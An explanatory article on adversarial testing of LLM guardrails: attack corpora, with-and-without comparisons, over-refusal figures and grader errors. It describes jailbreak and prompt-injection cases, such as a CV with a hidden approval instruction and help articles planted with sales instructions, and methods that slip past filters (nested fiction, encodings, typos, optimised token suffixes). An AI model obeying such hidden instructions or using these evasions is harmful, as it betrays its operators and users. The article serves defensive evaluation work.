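# Adversarial testing of guardrail configurations: attack corpora, with-and-without comparisons, and regressions

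## Guardrail configurations and what a test of one asks

A guardrail is a safety filter outside a large language model (the kind of program behind chatbots such as ChatGPT) that inspects, blocks or changes the model's inputs or outputs. Developers install guardrails to catch requests for dangerous help, leaks of personal data and attempts to make the model work against its operator. Most guardrails have several layers. One may search a message for forbidden phrases, while another runs a classifier, a program trained on examples to distinguish attacks from ordinary requests.

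Developers also train language models themselves to refuse harmful requests. This training changes a model's weights, the numbers that determine what text it produces. A guardrail doesn't change the weights, so an operator can add one to a model that somebody else built and can replace a guardrail layer without retraining anything. *SoK* (Wang, Ji and colleagues, 2025), a survey of more than forty guardrails, counts an attack as successful only if the guardrail allows the exchange and the model produces the harmful content instead of refusing.

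In a support bot that looks up company documents before it answers, one guardrail layer can check the user's message, another the retrieved documents, and a third the model's answer. NVIDIA's *Guardrails Configuration*, part of the manual for its open-source toolkit NeMo Guardrails, also covers layers that steer the conversation and layers that check the model's use of outside tools. In the simplest arrangement, input layers check the user's message first. If they find it unsafe, the user gets a stock refusal and the model never receives the message. Otherwise the model writes a response, the output layers check it, and the user gets either the response or a refusal. Wang and colleagues also describe layers that read the model's internal signals during generation, but customers of commercial models usually lack the access these layers need.

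### Surface layers and semantic layers

A surface layer judges wording or text statistics, while a semantic layer judges the meaning of a text or the request it contains. Red Hat's tutorial *Developing LLM guardrail configs locally with NeMo Guardrails* (2026) builds a simple example of each. Its surface layer is a pattern filter that blocks any message containing one stock phrase telling the model to drop its earlier instructions. Replacing one letter with its accented form gets the phrase through. A much longer list of patterns catches more of the obvious attacks, but reworded ones still pass, and the filter also blocks requests for help with a laptop's recovery mode or a stuck webcam effect.

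The tutorial's semantic layer is a classifier with about 200 million parameters, small by language-model standards. It blocks a message if its "injection" score reaches a threshold, set here at 0.5. It let the laptop and webcam questions through and blocked most of the reworded attacks, but Red Hat tried only thirteen messages and says that is too few for any meaningful conclusion.

Some surface layers use statistics instead of patterns. Perplexity, for example, measures how badly a language model predicts a text. Ordinary prose scores low and a string of random characters scores high. Some automated attacks append such a string to a harmful request, and a filter that blocks high-perplexity inputs catches them. Wang and colleagues group perplexity filters with trained classifiers because the calculation needs a language model. But the score measures only how predictable the wording is, not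 what the user is requesting. Alotaibi and Ahmed (2026), in *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?*, make the distinction that matters for testing by putting their likelihood filter in a "token surface" family and their large safety classifier in a "semantic" one.

Builders add a semantic layer to a surface layer mainly because attackers can reword their attacks. In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a December 2025 post from the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, David C warns against lists of known bad phrases because an attacker has endless ways to rephrase. Perplexity filters are similarly weak against attacks in fluent prose, as *Breaking the Assumptions* (2026) points out. Wang and colleagues trace how input checks developed in response. Early ones measured perplexity, later ones assessed whether the whole input was harmful, and some recent ones have a language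 model summarise the user's intention before it judges the input.

The older layers stay in use because they are transparent and often fast. When a pattern matches, the operator can see which one. Red Hat's log shows about 12 milliseconds for a pattern check and roughly 90 for the classifier on a laptop. Some surface layers are slower, though. NVIDIA's *Jailbreak Protection* reports average times of 115 milliseconds to more than three seconds for its perplexity checks, depending on hardware and set-up.

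Security engineers call the practice of stacking safeguards defence in depth. The second key update to the *International AI Safety Report 2025*, a government-backed review of the research, gives the usual reason for it, which is that every technique has limits and several layers can make up for the flaws of any one. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* adds that developers increasingly combine safety-trained models with input filters, output filters and other monitors, but that attackers still succeed at a high rate. An extra layer helps only if it stops something the rest of the system would have let through, and this has to be measured. Alotaibi and Ahmed complain that people recommend stacking safeguards without first checking that each added layer helps.

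### Jailbreaks and prompt injections

In a jailbreak, a user tries to get the model to break its rules, for example by wrapping a harmful request in a fictional scene. In a prompt injection, an attacker hides instructions in content that the model reads. David C explains that this works because an application typically joins the developer's instructions and the outside content into a single prompt, and the model has no firm boundary between the text it should obey and the text it should only read. His example is a recruiter's system that scores CVs. An applicant adds invisible text to a CV telling the system to approve it, and the system may comply. The recruiter, who is the user, has done nothing wrong, and the applicant has no direct access to the system.

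People confuse the two terms, as Willison (2024), a software developer who blogs about language models, has complained. Red Hat's tutorial, for example, presents its whole exercise as a defence against prompt injection, although every message in it comes from the user and several are ordinary jailbreaks.

A layer that checks only the recruiter's question never receives the CV, so it gives no verdict on the hidden instruction. A layer that does receive the CV may still miss the instruction, because approving a job applicant is not harmful in itself and a classifier trained to spot requests for weapons or fraud has no reason to flag it. The instruction is an attack only because it came from the CV. A filter can therefore do well against jailbreaks and poorly against prompt injections, or the reverse.

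### What counts as one configuration

A configuration is the exact set of layers, with their order, settings (including every threshold), versions, combining rule and protected model. The combining rule turns the verdicts of several layers into a single decision, for instance by blocking whenever any one layer does. The protected model is part of the definition because its own refusals affect whether an attack succeeds, and those refusals depend on more than which model is used. Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, write a system's response as R = L(P; φ), where L is the system, P is the prompt and φ is everything else that governs the output, including the system prompt (the developer's standing instructions), the temperature (how random the choice of words is) and the length limit.

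Two filters whose configuration files differ only in one threshold can block different messages. For example, one of NVIDIA's surface checks divides an input's length by its perplexity and blocks the input if the result exceeds 89.79, so it catches long, predictable texts. On NVIDIA's own data, this default detects 31.19% of jailbreaks and wrongly flags 7.44% of other inputs. Raising the threshold lowers both rates.

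A threshold can also control which exchanges reach a given layer. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (2026) describes a filter in which a lightweight probe checks every exchange and sends only those that score above a threshold, about 5.5% of traffic, to a stronger classifier. Raising that threshold would send fewer exchanges to the stronger classifier, so an attack it would have caught could get through even though its own settings hadn't changed.

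If all the layers inspect the same text and any one block is final, reordering them changes the amount of computation but not the outcome. Red Hat suggests putting the pattern filter first because an early match saves running the classifier. Order can affect the outcome when a layer alters the text. A sample configuration in NVIDIA's manual runs two checks on the user's message and then masks personal data in it. If the masking ran first, both checks would receive the masked text instead of the original.

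Running layers in parallel raises the same difficulty. NVIDIA warns that when a layer changes the input, parallel and sequential runs can give different results. According to its *Configuration Reference*, input layers run in parallel only if the operator turns that setting on. Alotaibi and Ahmed, whose seven safeguards include some that change what the model receives, state without qualification that the same seven in another order are "a different system", and that an estimate from one order does not carry over to the other.

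Even a complete configuration file may not show how its layers were run. NVIDIA's toolkit has two engines for executing layers. Operators have to switch on the newer one, which runs a short list of supported layers in parallel. If a file contains any layer outside that list, the software issues a warning and falls back to the older engine. Adding one unsupported layer to a working file may therefore change how all the existing layers run. A tester who compares only the two files could then attribute to the new layer an effect that came from the engine. A careful tester records the engine and its version along with the layers.

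### Attack success rate and false refusal

Two quantities describe how a configuration performs. The attack success rate is the share of attacks that obtain the harmful result from the whole system:

attack success rate = attacks that obtain the harmful result ÷ attacks tried

Because this definition covers the whole system, an attack that the guardrail lets through but the model refuses does not raise the attack success rate. Wang and colleagues count such attacks in a separate figure, the share of attacks that get past the guardrail, whatever the model then does with them. Chouldechova and colleagues caution that an attack success rate describes one collection of attacks under one standard of success. Claiming that one system is safer than another therefore requires evidence that both rates measure the same thing.

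A false refusal is a harmless request that gets no answer, whether a layer or the model refused it. Alotaibi and Ahmed count this way because the user is left without help in either case. Wang and colleagues count only the harmless requests that the guardrail itself flags. This narrower count is useful for finding a faulty layer, but it misses refusals by the model. A model without any guardrail refuses some harmless requests, and a layer that rewrites the prompt or adds instructions can cause the model to refuse more of them without blocking them itself.

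Neither quantity means much without the other. A filter that blocks every message has an attack success rate of zero but is useless, and one that blocks nothing adds no false refusals but gives no protection. Real systems can come close to the first extreme. The seven safeguards that Alotaibi and Ahmed assembled let about 2% of attacks succeed, but left unanswered 83% of the harmless requests that resembled harmful ones.

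Alotaibi and Ahmed set each adjustable threshold so that its layer blocked 1% of a separate collection of 805 ordinary instructions. This gave those layers the same rate of false refusals on that collection before any attack began, but a threshold that blocks 1% of one set of harmless requests may block far more of another. *Constitutional Classifiers++* reports a measure of discovered weaknesses alongside the share of real customer queries that the system refused, which was 0.05% for its final version. That share includes any harmful queries that were refused, so it is not strictly a rate of false refusals, but it comes from real use rather than from requests that researchers wrote to be difficult.

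### Three questions

NVIDIA's *LLM Vulnerability Scanning* describes an early test across configurations. NVIDIA ran an automated attack tool against four versions of one sample chatbot: the bare model, the model with general instructions, the second version with added rules that keep the conversation on topic, and the third version with added checks in which a language model reviews the input and output. The chatbot's model is now long out of date, and NVIDIA acknowledges that it did not examine whether the defences also blocked legitimate requests. The design is still a good illustration of what a tester wants to find out.

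The tester first needs to know which attacks each configuration stops. A single overall percentage doesn't show this, because a filter may stop nearly every attack of one type and almost none of another. NVIDIA broke its results down into twelve categories for this reason.

To find out what the added layer changed, the tester has to compare two configurations that differ only in that layer. If the operator installed a semantic layer in the same week as a new version of the protected model, a fall in the attack success rate could be due to either. The comparison also has to include harmless requests, to show whether the layer wrongly blocks them.

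The remaining question is whether the new configuration lets through anything the old one stopped. Adding a layer can reduce protection against some attacks. When NVIDIA added its last set of checks, the protection rate fell in one of the twelve categories. Totals can hide such losses. Suppose a configuration stops 80 of 100 attacks, and 85 after the operator adds a semantic layer. The new configuration may stop everything the old one did plus five more attacks, or it may stop all twenty that used to succeed and let through fifteen that used to fail. Only a record of each attack's outcome under both configurations can distinguish these cases.

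## What an attack corpus contains and what it can stand for

An attack corpus is a curated, versioned collection of attack inputs with the expected outcome of each. A tester who runs the same corpus against two configurations can compare their outcomes attack by attack. The results cover only the attacks in the corpus, so a filter with a perfect score may still fail against others.

Some published collections contain harmful requests but no real attempts to disguise them. Plain requests are usually the easiest for a filter to catch, so a score on them is a poor guide to how the filter handles attacks. *JailbreakBench* (Chao, Debenedetti and colleagues, 2024) provides a list of 100 harmful requests and, separately, a collection of prompts that various attack methods produced from those requests.

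### One record, field by field

The CV with invisible text makes a good example. A tester might record it like this:

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Input | A recruiter's ordinary request to score a CV, plus a CV file with a hidden instruction to approve the applicant |
| Family | Instructions hidden in a document |
| Source | In-house tester, adapting a published example |
| Date | December 2025 for the published example, January 2026 for this version |
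| Intended target | Any application that passes CVs to a language model |
| Expected outcome | The CV gets the score it would get without the hidden text, or goes to a person for review |
| Layer expected to stop it | The layer that checks retrieved documents |

The input has to include both the question and the file, with a note of where each enters the system. If the tester saves only the sentence hidden in the file and later pastes it into the chat box, the test reaches the layer that checks user messages but not the one that checks files.

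An attack family is a group of attacks that work by the same general method. *Systematizing LLM Prompt Security* (Hong, Wu and colleagues, 2026) sorts jailbreaks into families that include encoding the text, replacing sensitive words with synonyms, splitting a request into innocent-looking parts, and hiding its purpose behind a story or an academic pretext. An attack can have several labels in this scheme because attackers combine methods. A tester who wants family totals that add up should therefore choose one main family for each record and keep the rest as secondary labels.

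An attack's source and date help show whether a layer's developer could have trained on it. If the attack appeared on a public website a year before the classifier's release, the classifier may block the attack because it memorized the text.

An attack's intended target matters because an attack tuned to one model may do nothing to another. (In JailbreakBench, the "target" field instead holds the opening of the compliant answer that the attacker hopes for.) The tester should also run each attack on the model without any guardrail and save the result. Hong and colleagues found that one small model, Ministral-8B, gave harmful answers to 55.2% of plain harmful requests, but to an average of only 24.8% across sixteen attack methods that rewrote those requests. In some cases the model could not work out what the rewritten text was asking. An attack that fails for this reason without a guardrail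 can't show that a new guardrail layer reduces the attack success rate.

The expected outcome is often harder to specify than "blocked". In the CV example, the attack fails if the system either ignores the hidden text or sends the file to a person. The tester has to decide in advance which outcomes are acceptable, or the grader will decide case by case.

The last field does not affect the attack success rate, which covers the whole system. But if the document layer misses the hidden instruction and the model ignores it, the tester learns that protection against this attack depends on the model and could be lost if the model is replaced.

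### Choosing what goes in

The mix of attack families in a corpus can change the overall block rate more than the filter does. Suppose a pattern filter stops 95% of attacks that use stock phrases and 10% of reworded ones. It would stop 86.5% of a corpus with 90 stock-phrase attacks and 10 reworded ones, but 52.5% of an even mix. A guard model (a semantic layer that uses a language model trained to label text safe or unsafe) can also do well against one family and much worse against another. *Adversarial Prompt Evaluation*, a benchmark of guardrails, attributes some defences' failures against new attacks to the narrow range of jailbreaks used to develop them.

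A balanced corpus therefore has enough attacks in every family to report each one separately. With ten attacks in a family, a single changed outcome moves its rate by ten percentage points. Each family also needs more than one attack method. When Hong and colleagues compared families on models they could reach only through the public interface, attacks that transform the prompt had an advantage of 2.3 points. Leaving out one method turned that into a deficit of 1.7 points. A corpus with equal numbers in each family still doesn't represent real traffic, because its proportions aren't based on counts of what attackers send.

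A corpus for comparing filters needs harmless look-alikes alongside the attacks. Without them, a filter that reacts to a topic or a word will appear to detect intent. Chao and colleagues pair each harmful request with a harmless one on the same topic. One pair consists of a request for help running a fraudulent charity and a question about businesses that have misused donations. A filter that blocks both is probably reacting to the topic. The match for the CV record might be an honest CV from a security researcher whose job history describes hidden instructions in visible text.

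The corpus also needs both single-turn attacks, which consist of one message, and multi-turn attacks, which spread over a conversation. Each message in a multi-turn attack may look harmless on its own, so a layer that reads only the latest message can miss the attack. Multi-turn attacks are awkward to reuse because the attacker's third message responds to the model's second answer, and a different configuration may give a different second answer. The tester can replay the saved messages, which may no longer make sense, or let a program write new ones, but then the configurations won't receive identical inputs.

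Held-out attacks are attacks that nobody uses while building or tuning the configuration. They show whether what a layer has learned carries over to attacks its builders hadn't seen. A random split is a weak way to choose them, because jailbreak collections contain many near-copies and a split can put one copy on each side. Chao and colleagues found duplicates in many earlier datasets. Holding back a whole family of attacks, or everything from one source, is stricter. Once a team adjusts a threshold in response to failures on held-out attacks, those attacks no longer count as held out.

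Finally, each version of the corpus should stay fixed. When testers add attacks, including past regressions, they should create a new version and run the old configuration on it too. If last month's filter stopped 80% of the attacks in version 1 and this month's stops 76% of those in version 2, the difference may come entirely from the new attacks.

### Public corpora

JailbreakBench is a deliberately small benchmark, with 100 harmful requests in ten categories based on OpenAI's usage policies. About 55% of the requests are original, 18% come from the older AdvBench dataset, and 27% come from a competition and another benchmark, HarmBench. Its store of attacks records each prompt, the model's response, the verdict and the number of queries the attack needed. Chao and colleagues built the benchmark so that researchers could reproduce one another's results. The store grows as people submit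 attacks, so a tester who uses it should keep a dated copy.

*OR-Bench* (2024) is the best-known large collection of harmless requests, with 80,000 prompts in ten categories that models tend to refuse too often, such as violence and privacy. Its developers generated 2,000 harmful "seed" prompts per category, removed duplicates, rewrote each seed into five prompts meant to be harmless, and used an automatic moderator to discard the ones that were still harmful. Among the oldest models tested, one version of GPT-3.5 refused 49% of the prompts and Claude 2.1 refused 73%. Newer models refuse less, so *OR-Bench* also includes a harder set of about 1,000 prompts that at least three of the largest or newest models had rejected. That set is useful for ranking configurations, but its refusal rates will be far higher than those ordinary users see, because its prompts were selected for having been refused.

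Other collections test models more broadly. HarmBench has 510 harmful behaviours, and AILuminate, from the industry consortium MLCommons, has more than 43,000 prompts in twelve hazard categories. Both use only single-turn exchanges, according to *Proprietary Problems* (Conley and Chang, 2026), a report from the networking and security company Cisco.

The largest recent corpus is JailbreakDB, which Hong and colleagues assembled while reviewing 272 papers. It holds 445,752 jailbreaks from 48 sources, each a pair of system prompt and user message, and 1,094,122 harmless prompts from 14 sources. It is useful because it covers so many attacks and records where each prompt came from. For their main experiment, though, they used only 100 harmful requests, drawn from three benchmarks, HarmBench, JailbreakBench and AIR-Bench. They chose 50 that models often answered even without an attack, as a hard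 test of the defences, and 50 that models rarely answered, as a hard test of the attacks. Each request had a fixed identifier, so they could match its outcomes with and without an attack or a defence. For such comparisons, a small, well-documented set can be more useful than a much larger one that is loosely sorted. They released the results as a separate dataset of 166,200 outputs for harmful requests and 25,800 for harmless ones.

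### Newly written prompts and contamination

Public corpora become more prone to contamination as they grow more popular. Contamination occurs when test inputs, or close copies of them, are among the examples that developers used to train the system under test. The system can then score well by recognising those inputs, and the score overstates how well it will do against new ones.

Young (2025), in *Evaluating the Robustness of Large Language Model Safety Guardrails Against Adversarial Attacks*, looked for a gap of this kind by running ten guard models on 1,445 prompts, 1,300 from public datasets and 145 new. Most of the new prompts placed a harmful aim in a plausible professional setting, such as research or corporate security. He measured accuracy, the share of all prompts, harmful and harmless, that a guard model classified as expected.

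Qwen3Guard-8B, from Alibaba, had the highest accuracy on the public prompts and the largest drop, falling 57.2 percentage points from 91.0% to 33.8% on the new prompts. IBM's Granite-Guardian-3.2-5B had the smallest drop, 6.5 points, from 56.2% to 49.7%. It still did not offer good protection, since it was wrong about half the time on the new prompts and not much less often on the public ones.

The two sets also differ in their share of harmless prompts, which make up about 500 of the 1,300 public prompts but only 10 of the 145 new ones. A guard model that lets nearly everything through therefore loses accuracy on the new set even if it catches attacks at the same rate. Meta's Llama Guard 3 8B has a reported drop of 26.2 points, but Young's published totals imply that it caught 21% or 22% of the public attacks and between 19% and 27% of the new ones. Its drop therefore comes almost entirely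 from the smaller share of harmless prompts. The totals imply that Qwen3Guard caught about 90% of the public attacks and between 29% and 36% of the new ones. Contamination is one possible cause of this fall in its catch rate.

Another explanation is that the new prompts are harder. Many public prompts state a harmful aim openly, while the new ones conceal it, and Young acknowledges that he may have favoured styles he expected to work. Some expected outcomes are also debatable. In one example, a person who claims to work for a vendor asks about access to a company's vendor database, and a real vendor could send the same message. Young reports high agreement between annotators on the labels, but a guard model that sees only the message has little information to tell the two apart. He says his results can't prove contamination.

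His study also found that two guard models sometimes answered the harmful request themselves instead of giving a verdict. Granite-Guardian-3.2-5B did this in 11.1% of responses and NVIDIA's Nemotron-Safety-8B in 13.6%. A tester who saves only the parsed verdict, "blocked" or "allowed", would miss this failure.

### Altered inputs and a reworded attack

A more direct way to look for contamination is to change only an attack's wording, keeping its request and method. Bassani and Sanchez (2025) did this in *On Guardrail Models’ Robustness to Mutations and Adversarial Attacks*, as part of a larger test at the European Commission's Joint Research Centre. They tested 13 dedicated guard models and two set-ups of the general model Mistral 7B. They started with 100 plainly unsafe prompts and 100 safe ones, then altered both sets with typing errors, disguised keywords, ciphers and known jailbreak methods.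 They also wrote veiled versions of the unsafe prompts by hand, because automatic rewriting often changed the meaning.

Small alterations were often enough to get an unsafe prompt past a guard model. Llama Guard 3 8B, by far the most downloaded guard model at the time, missed 1 of the 100 unsafe prompts in their original form and 32 in their veiled versions. It missed 20 when the prompts contained typing errors and 87 when they were encoded and presented as programming tasks, counting the most effective variant of each prompt in both cases.

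The best results look worse once the safe prompts are counted. IBM's Granite Guardian models missed almost no unsafe prompts with typing errors, but Granite Guardian 3 2B also flagged between 40% and 62% of the safe prompts with such errors, up from 3% without them. In Morse code, it flagged every prompt, safe or unsafe. It was reacting to the odd spelling or the code and could not tell the requests apart. If a corpus altered only its attacks, this model would appear to understand the prompts when it doesn't, so the harmless look-alikes need the same alterations.

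The rewording test used DeepInception, an attack that places a request inside nested fictional scenes. The four Granite Guardian models missed at most 2% of unsafe prompts in the published version of this attack. Bassani and Sanchez reworded the template but kept its logic. When each prompt used the scene that worked best for it, the same four models missed between 29% and 98%. The miss rates of Google's two ShieldGemma models rose from 27% to 87% and from 33% to 80%. The researchers conclude that these models may have seen DeepInception or something like it in training.

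This is better evidence of prior exposure than Young's gap, because the underlying requests stayed the same. It isn't conclusive, because the rewritten template also worked better against guard models with no particular sign of exposure, such as Llama Guard 3 8B, whose misses rose from 15% to 68%. Part of the effect may therefore come from the new wording being more evasive. The case is stronger for Granite Guardian 3 2B, which also flagged all 100 safe prompts in each of the five original scenes. This suggests that it recognised the template.

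Bassani and Sanchez say their results have only "negative predictive power". Their prompts are very unsafe, so a guard model that fails on them has a real weakness, but passing doesn't rule out failures on subtler prompts. They tested the guard models alone, so the miss rates are not attack success rates for a whole system.

### One message or a conversation

Almost everything in the public corpora and in these two studies is single-turn. Conley and Chang compared single-turn and multi-turn attacks on 15 commercial models. They tested the models without system prompts or filters, so their figures show what a guardrail would have to handle but don't measure how well any guardrail works.

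Each model received 2,006 single-turn prompts, and the models together received 6,986 multi-turn attacks in 1,456 conversations. Single-turn attack success rates ranged from 2.19% to 64.91%, and multi-turn rates from 7.89% to 88.30%. Multi-turn attacks succeeded more often than single-turn ones against OpenAI's GPT-5.4 (24.68% versus 2.74%) and Google's Gemini 3 Pro (73.35% versus 18.10%). They succeeded less often against Amazon's three Nova models, including Nova Micro (30.85% versus 64.91%). A tester with only the single-turn results would rank Gemini 3 Pro well ahead of Nova Micro, but the multi-turn results reverse that order.

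The two tests differ in more than the number of turns. The single-turn test used a fixed set of prompts, which Cisco's team deliberately filled with attacks that had high success rates. In the conversations, the attacker could respond to what the model had just said. Some of the increase for models like GPT-5.4 may therefore come from the attacker's ability to adapt, and some of the Nova models' decrease from especially strong single-turn attacks. Conley and Chang present the work as a comparison and make no causal claim.

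SC Media, a security news site, quotes Cisco's conclusion that protection has to move outside the model, to guardrails and monitoring among other measures. The results support the premise that the models alone are not enough, but they don't show whether a filter would do better in a long conversation. Testing that requires a corpus that includes conversations and a run with the filter switched on.

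### Fixed corpora and adaptive attacks

In an adaptive attack, the attacker tries an input, observes how the configuration being attacked responds, and adjusts the next attempt. A fixed corpus contains only finished inputs. Some may have been developed through adaptive attacks on another system, but they do not change in response to the configuration under test.

The main objection to fixed corpora is that they make a filter look stronger than it is. Real attackers don't stop after one refusal, and they need only one success. Chao and colleagues point out that when a tester runs attacks developed against an unprotected model on a protected one, the resulting attack success rate is only a lower bound on what the strongest attacker could achieve. They therefore want each defence tested against attacks tailored to it.

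Bassani and Sanchez's results show how loose the bound can be, even without new attacks. They put 100 unsafe prompts into 84 public jailbreak templates. Llama Guard 3 8B missed only 10% of the resulting inputs, but every prompt got through in at least one template, so an attacker who tried every template would have succeeded with any of the prompts. If each of 84 attempts had an independent 10% chance of success, the chance of at least one success would be 1 − 0.9⁸⁴, or more than 99.9%. Real templates aren't independent, but a guardrail can have a low average miss rate and still almost always fail against an attacker who tries many templates.

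Attacks found by searching against the specific filter succeed even more often. In another part of the study, the researchers used an optimisation program to find short strings that would make each guard model label an unsafe prompt safe. Adding a single token (a word or fragment of a word) worked 44.5% of the time on average, and adding four worked between 81% and 100% of the time, depending on the guard model. The program needs access to the guard model's internal calculations. Outsiders don't have that access when a filter runs on a company's own servers, unless the company uses a public guard model. Other searches need only the system's replies. Hong and colleagues found that OpenAI's GPT-5.2, without an added defence, gave harmful answers to 4.7% of requests on average across sixteen attack methods. Most of the fixed rewritings had almost no effect, but GPTFuzzer, a program that keeps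 revising its prompts based on the model's answers, got harmful answers to 41.8% of requests.

The objection is correct about strength, and it is a mistake to quote a fixed-corpus result as a filter's real-world protection rate. But fixed corpora are useful for testing what one added layer changed, because that comparison needs identical inputs on both sides. An adaptive attacker sends different messages to each configuration, so the outcomes can't be matched input by input. The result also depends on the attacker's skill, luck and budget. When Hong and colleagues changed only the language model that helped one program write its attacks, the program's success rate against the same target varied between 27% and 61%. A difference of that size could easily hide the effect of a new layer.

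Testing against a fixed corpus can show that a configuration fails on a specific attack, or that a change has fixed or broken specific cases, but not that the configuration is safe. A successful adaptive attack proves that a determined attacker can get through and shows roughly how much effort that takes. A failed one shows only that this attacker didn't succeed with this budget.

Testers can combine a corpus with an adaptive attack by adding the attack's successful inputs to the next version of the corpus. They need to keep track of which configuration the attack targeted, because inputs that succeeded against the old configuration can only show the new one doing as well or better. These inputs make almost any change look good, and they can't reveal a regression, which is an attack that the old configuration stopped and the new one lets through. To find regressions, testers need a corpus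 with many attacks that the old configuration stops, and they need to run the adaptive attack against the new configuration too. They then try each input that beat the new configuration on the old one, and count any that the old one stops as a regression.

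## When an attack counts as stopped

To count regressions, a tester needs a rule for when an attack counts as stopped. An attack can end in four ways: a layer blocks it, the model refuses it, the model answers harmlessly, or the attack succeeds. The attack success rate does not distinguish between blocks, refusals and harmless answers, but a tester who wants to know what one layer contributed has to count them separately. For the CV with a hidden instruction, the document layer may reject the file, or the model may decline to score it, give the score the applicant deserves, or approve the applicant as instructed.

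A layer makes a block decision when it determines that an input or output must not pass. The guardrail software can record these decisions, so a tester can calculate the block rate (attacks that trigger a block decision ÷ attacks tried) without reading any responses. To tell refusals, harmless answers and successes apart, the tester needs a grader, the person or program that decides whether a response counts as a successful attack.

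Many tests skip part of this work. In *Jev as an LLM Safety Guardrail*, Cognetti and Krishnamachari (2026) used Jev, a filter that returns a probability that a text is harmful, to screen the inputs and outputs of a small language model. They recorded input blocks, output blocks, refusals and answers, but did not separate harmful answers from harmless ones. One of them read 40 randomly chosen answers that the unprotected model had given to harmful prompts and found that six were safe, so counting every answer as a success would have overstated the attack success rate.

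### When block rates and attack success rates disagree

*Jailbreak and Prompt Injection Defense*, a small tutorial from Arize, which sells monitoring software for AI applications, shows how far the two rates can differ. The tutorial sends 14 messages to a customer-support chatbot in three configurations. The first has no layers, the second checks the user's message and the chatbot's reply, and the third also checks every document the chatbot retrieves. Some messages are direct attacks, such as attempts to make the chatbot reveal its system prompt. Others are ordinary customer questions that lead the chatbot to one of two help articles with a hidden instruction, for example to recommend a paid protection plan in every reply.

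| Attacks | Measure | No layers | Message and reply checks | Document check added |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct | Attack success rate | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Direct | Block rate | 0% | 100% | 100% |
| Hidden in documents | Attack success rate | 100% | 100% | 0% |
| Hidden in documents | Block rate | 0% | 0% | 0% |

The model refused every direct attack without the input filter, so the attack success rate was already zero when Arize added it. The block rate shows that the filter was working. Arize recommends the filter anyway because it saves the cost of running the model, leaves a clear record of the attempt, and would still be there if the operator switched to a weaker model. The last reason is plausible, but the tutorial doesn't test a weaker model.

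The document check was the only layer that helped against the attacks in documents. It removes the poisoned article and lets the model answer the customer. This lowers the attack success rate from 100% to 0%, but the check's block rate is zero because it never blocks the request. A tester should record the removal as a separate decision, or the result will look like a harmless answer that the model produced unaided.

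These percentages rest on very few attacks. Both poisoned articles contain a direct command, and Arize warns that a check for instructions could miss an instruction phrased as a description. The company calls the exercise "a demonstration, not a security assessment". In a fuller version of the tutorial, the block rate for direct attacks also varies. The input filter passes ambiguous messages to a language model, which labeled the same message "safe" three times and "attack" twice. The attack success rate stayed at 0% because the chatbot refused whenever the message got through.

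A guardrail can also have a high block rate and add almost no protection. Alotaibi and Ahmed collected 800 attack prompts and ran them all against each of their defense layers and against the undefended model. One layer was a probe, a small classifier that reads the model's internal signals. With Llama-2 as the protected model, the probe blocked 514 of the 800 prompts, but most of those would have failed anyway. The outcomes with and without the probe had a correlation of 0.965, where 1 would mean that exactly the same prompts succeeded.

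Suppose, for illustration, that 200 of the 800 prompts succeeded against the undefended model and that the probe's only effect was to stop some of those. A correlation of 0.965 with the undefended model would then mean that the probe's 514 blocks prevented about 11 successes. A surface layer that looks for unusual tokens blocked only 295 prompts, but its correlation was 0.520, so under the same assumptions it would have prevented about 134. A tester who ranked the two layers by block rate would choose the wrong one for these attacks.

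Llama-2 is an old model that refuses readily, so a guardrail layer can add little. But Cognetti and Krishnamachari's counts show a milder version of the same effect with a model that usually complied. Jev's input filter blocked 698 of 720 harmful prompts, but the number of answered prompts fell by only 510, from 527 to 17, because the model already refused the other 188 blocked prompts.

### How graders err

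The simplest grader searches a response for refusal phrases and counts the attack as successful if it finds none. Hong and colleagues object that this measures the format of a response and reveals little about its content. The grader can mistake a harmful answer that opens with a warning for a refusal, or a harmless answer for a successful attack. Cognetti and Krishnamachari's list of 14 refusal patterns misclassified a friendly answer about pineapples joining political parties as a refusal.

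Most tests now judge responses with a trained classifier or a general language model given grading instructions. *How Reliable Is Your Jailbreak Judge?* (2026) compared both kinds of judge with human majority verdicts on 596 responses. The classifier caught 97.4% of the responses that people considered harmful, but about one in six of those it flagged were harmless. The three general language models usually flagged fewer harmless responses, but the best of them caught only 65% of the harmful ones and the worst 6%. Putting harmless framing around an unchanged harmful text reversed each language model's verdict at least 57% of the time. A guardrail layer that adds a disclaimer to every reply could therefore lower the measured attack success rate while the harmful content still reaches the attacker.

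The verdict also depends on what the grader sees along with the response. Hong and colleagues gave one classifier the same saved responses twice, once with the attack prompt and once with the plain request behind it. The classifier judged between 83% and 94% of them harmful with the attack prompt, and between 3% and 18% with the plain request. Changing the grader, or only its instructions, between two runs can therefore change the results far more than most guardrail layers do.

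Studies differ on whether automated graders overstate or understate attack success. *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026), which used 6,442 responses with human labels, found that they greatly overstate it. Alotaibi and Ahmed found that their grader understated it. One of them labelled 618 responses without seeing the grader's verdicts and marked 494 as successes, while the grader marked 402. Most of these responses were in the sample because the grader had given inconsistent verdicts or declined to judge, so the gap is probably wider in the sample than in the whole collection. But even among 80 responses on which the grader had given the same verdict five times, the human disagreed with it on 17. Using the human labels raised the configurations' attack success rates by up to six percentage points.

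The same grader can understate or overstate the attack success rate, depending on how often attacks succeed. In *AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), a panel of three automated graders missed 23.6% of the true successes in a human-labelled sample and wrongly flagged 2.3% of the failures as successes. If those error rates held everywhere, a true success rate of 50% would be measured as 39%, because missed successes would far outnumber false ones. A true rate of 5% would be measured as 6%, because there would be many more failures to flag by mistake. A layer that cut the success rate from 50% to 5% would therefore look less effective than it is. More than a third of the successes recorded with the layer in place would also be false, and some of them could look like regressions.

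Language models used as graders sometimes refuse to give a verdict, as happened with 240 of 8,003 responses in Alotaibi and Ahmed's study. Many scripts would count these abstentions as failed attacks because the grader never reported a success, but a second grader judged 167 of them to be successes. Abstentions can also distort a comparison, because they are most common where attacks get through. The study's main attack succeeded against the undefended model 74% of the time with the abstentions resolved, and 66% with all of them counted as failures. The configuration with a guard model had no abstentions, because it blocked almost everything before the grader received it. Counting abstentions as failures would therefore have understated the guard model's contribution.

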